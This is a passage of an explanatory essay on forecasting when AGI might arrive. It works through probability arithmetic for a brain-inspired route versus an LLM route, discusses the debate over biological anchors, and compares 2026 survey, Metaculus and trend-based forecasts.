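This gives a forecaster two quantities to estimate, the wait until somebody finds the algorithm and the time needed to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding it is 2% each year and that building the machine then takes five years. To have a working machine within 20 years, somebody has to find the algorithm in the first 15, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. If building takes ten years, the chance falls to 18%. If building takes five years but the yearly chance of discovery is 1%, it falls to 14%. The lifetime anchor does not estimate the yearly chance of discovery, which is what the slow-search argument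 is mainly about.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to the whole approach. He argues that brains and AIs use computation so differently that you can learn almost nothing about how much an AI needs from how much a brain uses. The amount an AI needs depends on how good its designers' methods are, and it keeps falling as the methods improve. He accepts that AGI will arrive eventually, but thinks anyone who predicts a specific new feature of the far future has to overcome a lot of justified doubt.

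Moravec estimated in 1988 that a brain does about 10¹³ calculations per second and expected a supercomputer to match that speed before 2010. By 2010 the fastest supercomputer was more than 200 times as fast as that, but nobody knew how to make it intelligent. Yudkowsky noticed that Cotra's forecast date was about 30 years after her report, which is roughly how far ahead AI forecasts tend to be.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that biological anchors are meant to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. For instance, if a company could afford to repeat all the computation in evolution, it would be surprising if AGI were still out of reach. I think this is a reasonable defence of a loose upper limit on the date, but it doesn't justify the median estimate. For the brain route, the anchor is most useful for showing that computing power probably won't be the obstacle once someone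 has the right method.

### The first route to work sets the date

Suppose you think there's a 10% chance that somebody builds AGI from the brain's algorithms by some year, and a 30% chance that somebody builds it another way by then. If the two routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of AGI by that year is 37%.

The two routes may not be independent. The total stays at 30% if the brain route succeeds only in scenarios where the other route does too, and it rises to 40% if the two never both succeed. The next table also shows the total if you are more pessimistic about neuroscience and halve the brain route's chance.

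| How the routes are related | Brain route at 10% | Brain route at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain route succeeds only where the other does | 30% | 30% |
| Independent | 37% | 33.5% |
| Never both succeed | 40% | 35% |

Halving the brain route's chance from 10% to 5% lowers the total by at most five points, so doubts about neuroscience like Paul Allen's barely change it. The brain route would matter much more if you gave the other route only a 5% chance. If the two routes were independent, the total would then be 14.5% with the brain route at 10%, and 5% without it.

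Several factors could make the brain route and the LLM route succeed or fail together. Both need chips and money, and a war or a strict law could delay both. AI systems that are good at research would also help neuroscientists analyse recordings and test learning rules, so progress on LLMs may speed up the brain route. But investors may lose interest in brain-inspired work while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stalled because they couldn't keep learning after training, a company might pay a lot for a learning rule from the cortex. The brain route is therefore probably most valuable if LLMs do badly.

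The two routes could also merge. If an LLM developer solved the problem of lasting memory with an idea from the hippocampus, the result could count for both. A forecast that adds up a separate chance for each route would leave out this possibility, which is one of the likelier ways for neuroscience to contribute.

### What current forecasts include

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore very roughly 40%, or half of 80%. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, because the AI has to beat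 a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also commented that recent test results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress by a lot.

Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, had much earlier dates in July 2026. The median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question is about a system that can pass a long conversation test and, with suitable robotic parts, assemble a detailed model car from instructions. This requires some physical skill, which the institute's definition leaves out, yet the Metaculus date is earlier. Different definitions alone can't explain the gap of nearly 20 years, so the two groups must also disagree about the pace of progress.

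The AI Futures Project forecasts from trends in what AI systems can do. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If a system can do 16-hour tasks and the length doubles every four months, systems could do tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours after about seven doublings, or 28 months. This extrapolation assumes that the trend continues and that long, checkable tasks are a good guide to general ability.

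None of these three forecasts gives a separate date for brain-inspired AGI. The general forecasts include it in principle, since AGI reached by any route would count, while the trend in task length comes from LLM-based systems. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years for superintelligent brain-like AGI and Eliasmith's fifty years come closest to separate estimates, but each is one person's judgment. At least one older forecasting calculator had users enter separate probabilities for brain-like AI and other AI, then combined them as if they were independent.

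If the Metaculus date is about right, the brain route would have to succeed near the start of Byrnes's range to reach AGI first, but if the institute's experts are right, it has roughly another two decades. How much the speed of neuroscience affects the date of AGI therefore depends mostly on a forecast about LLMs.
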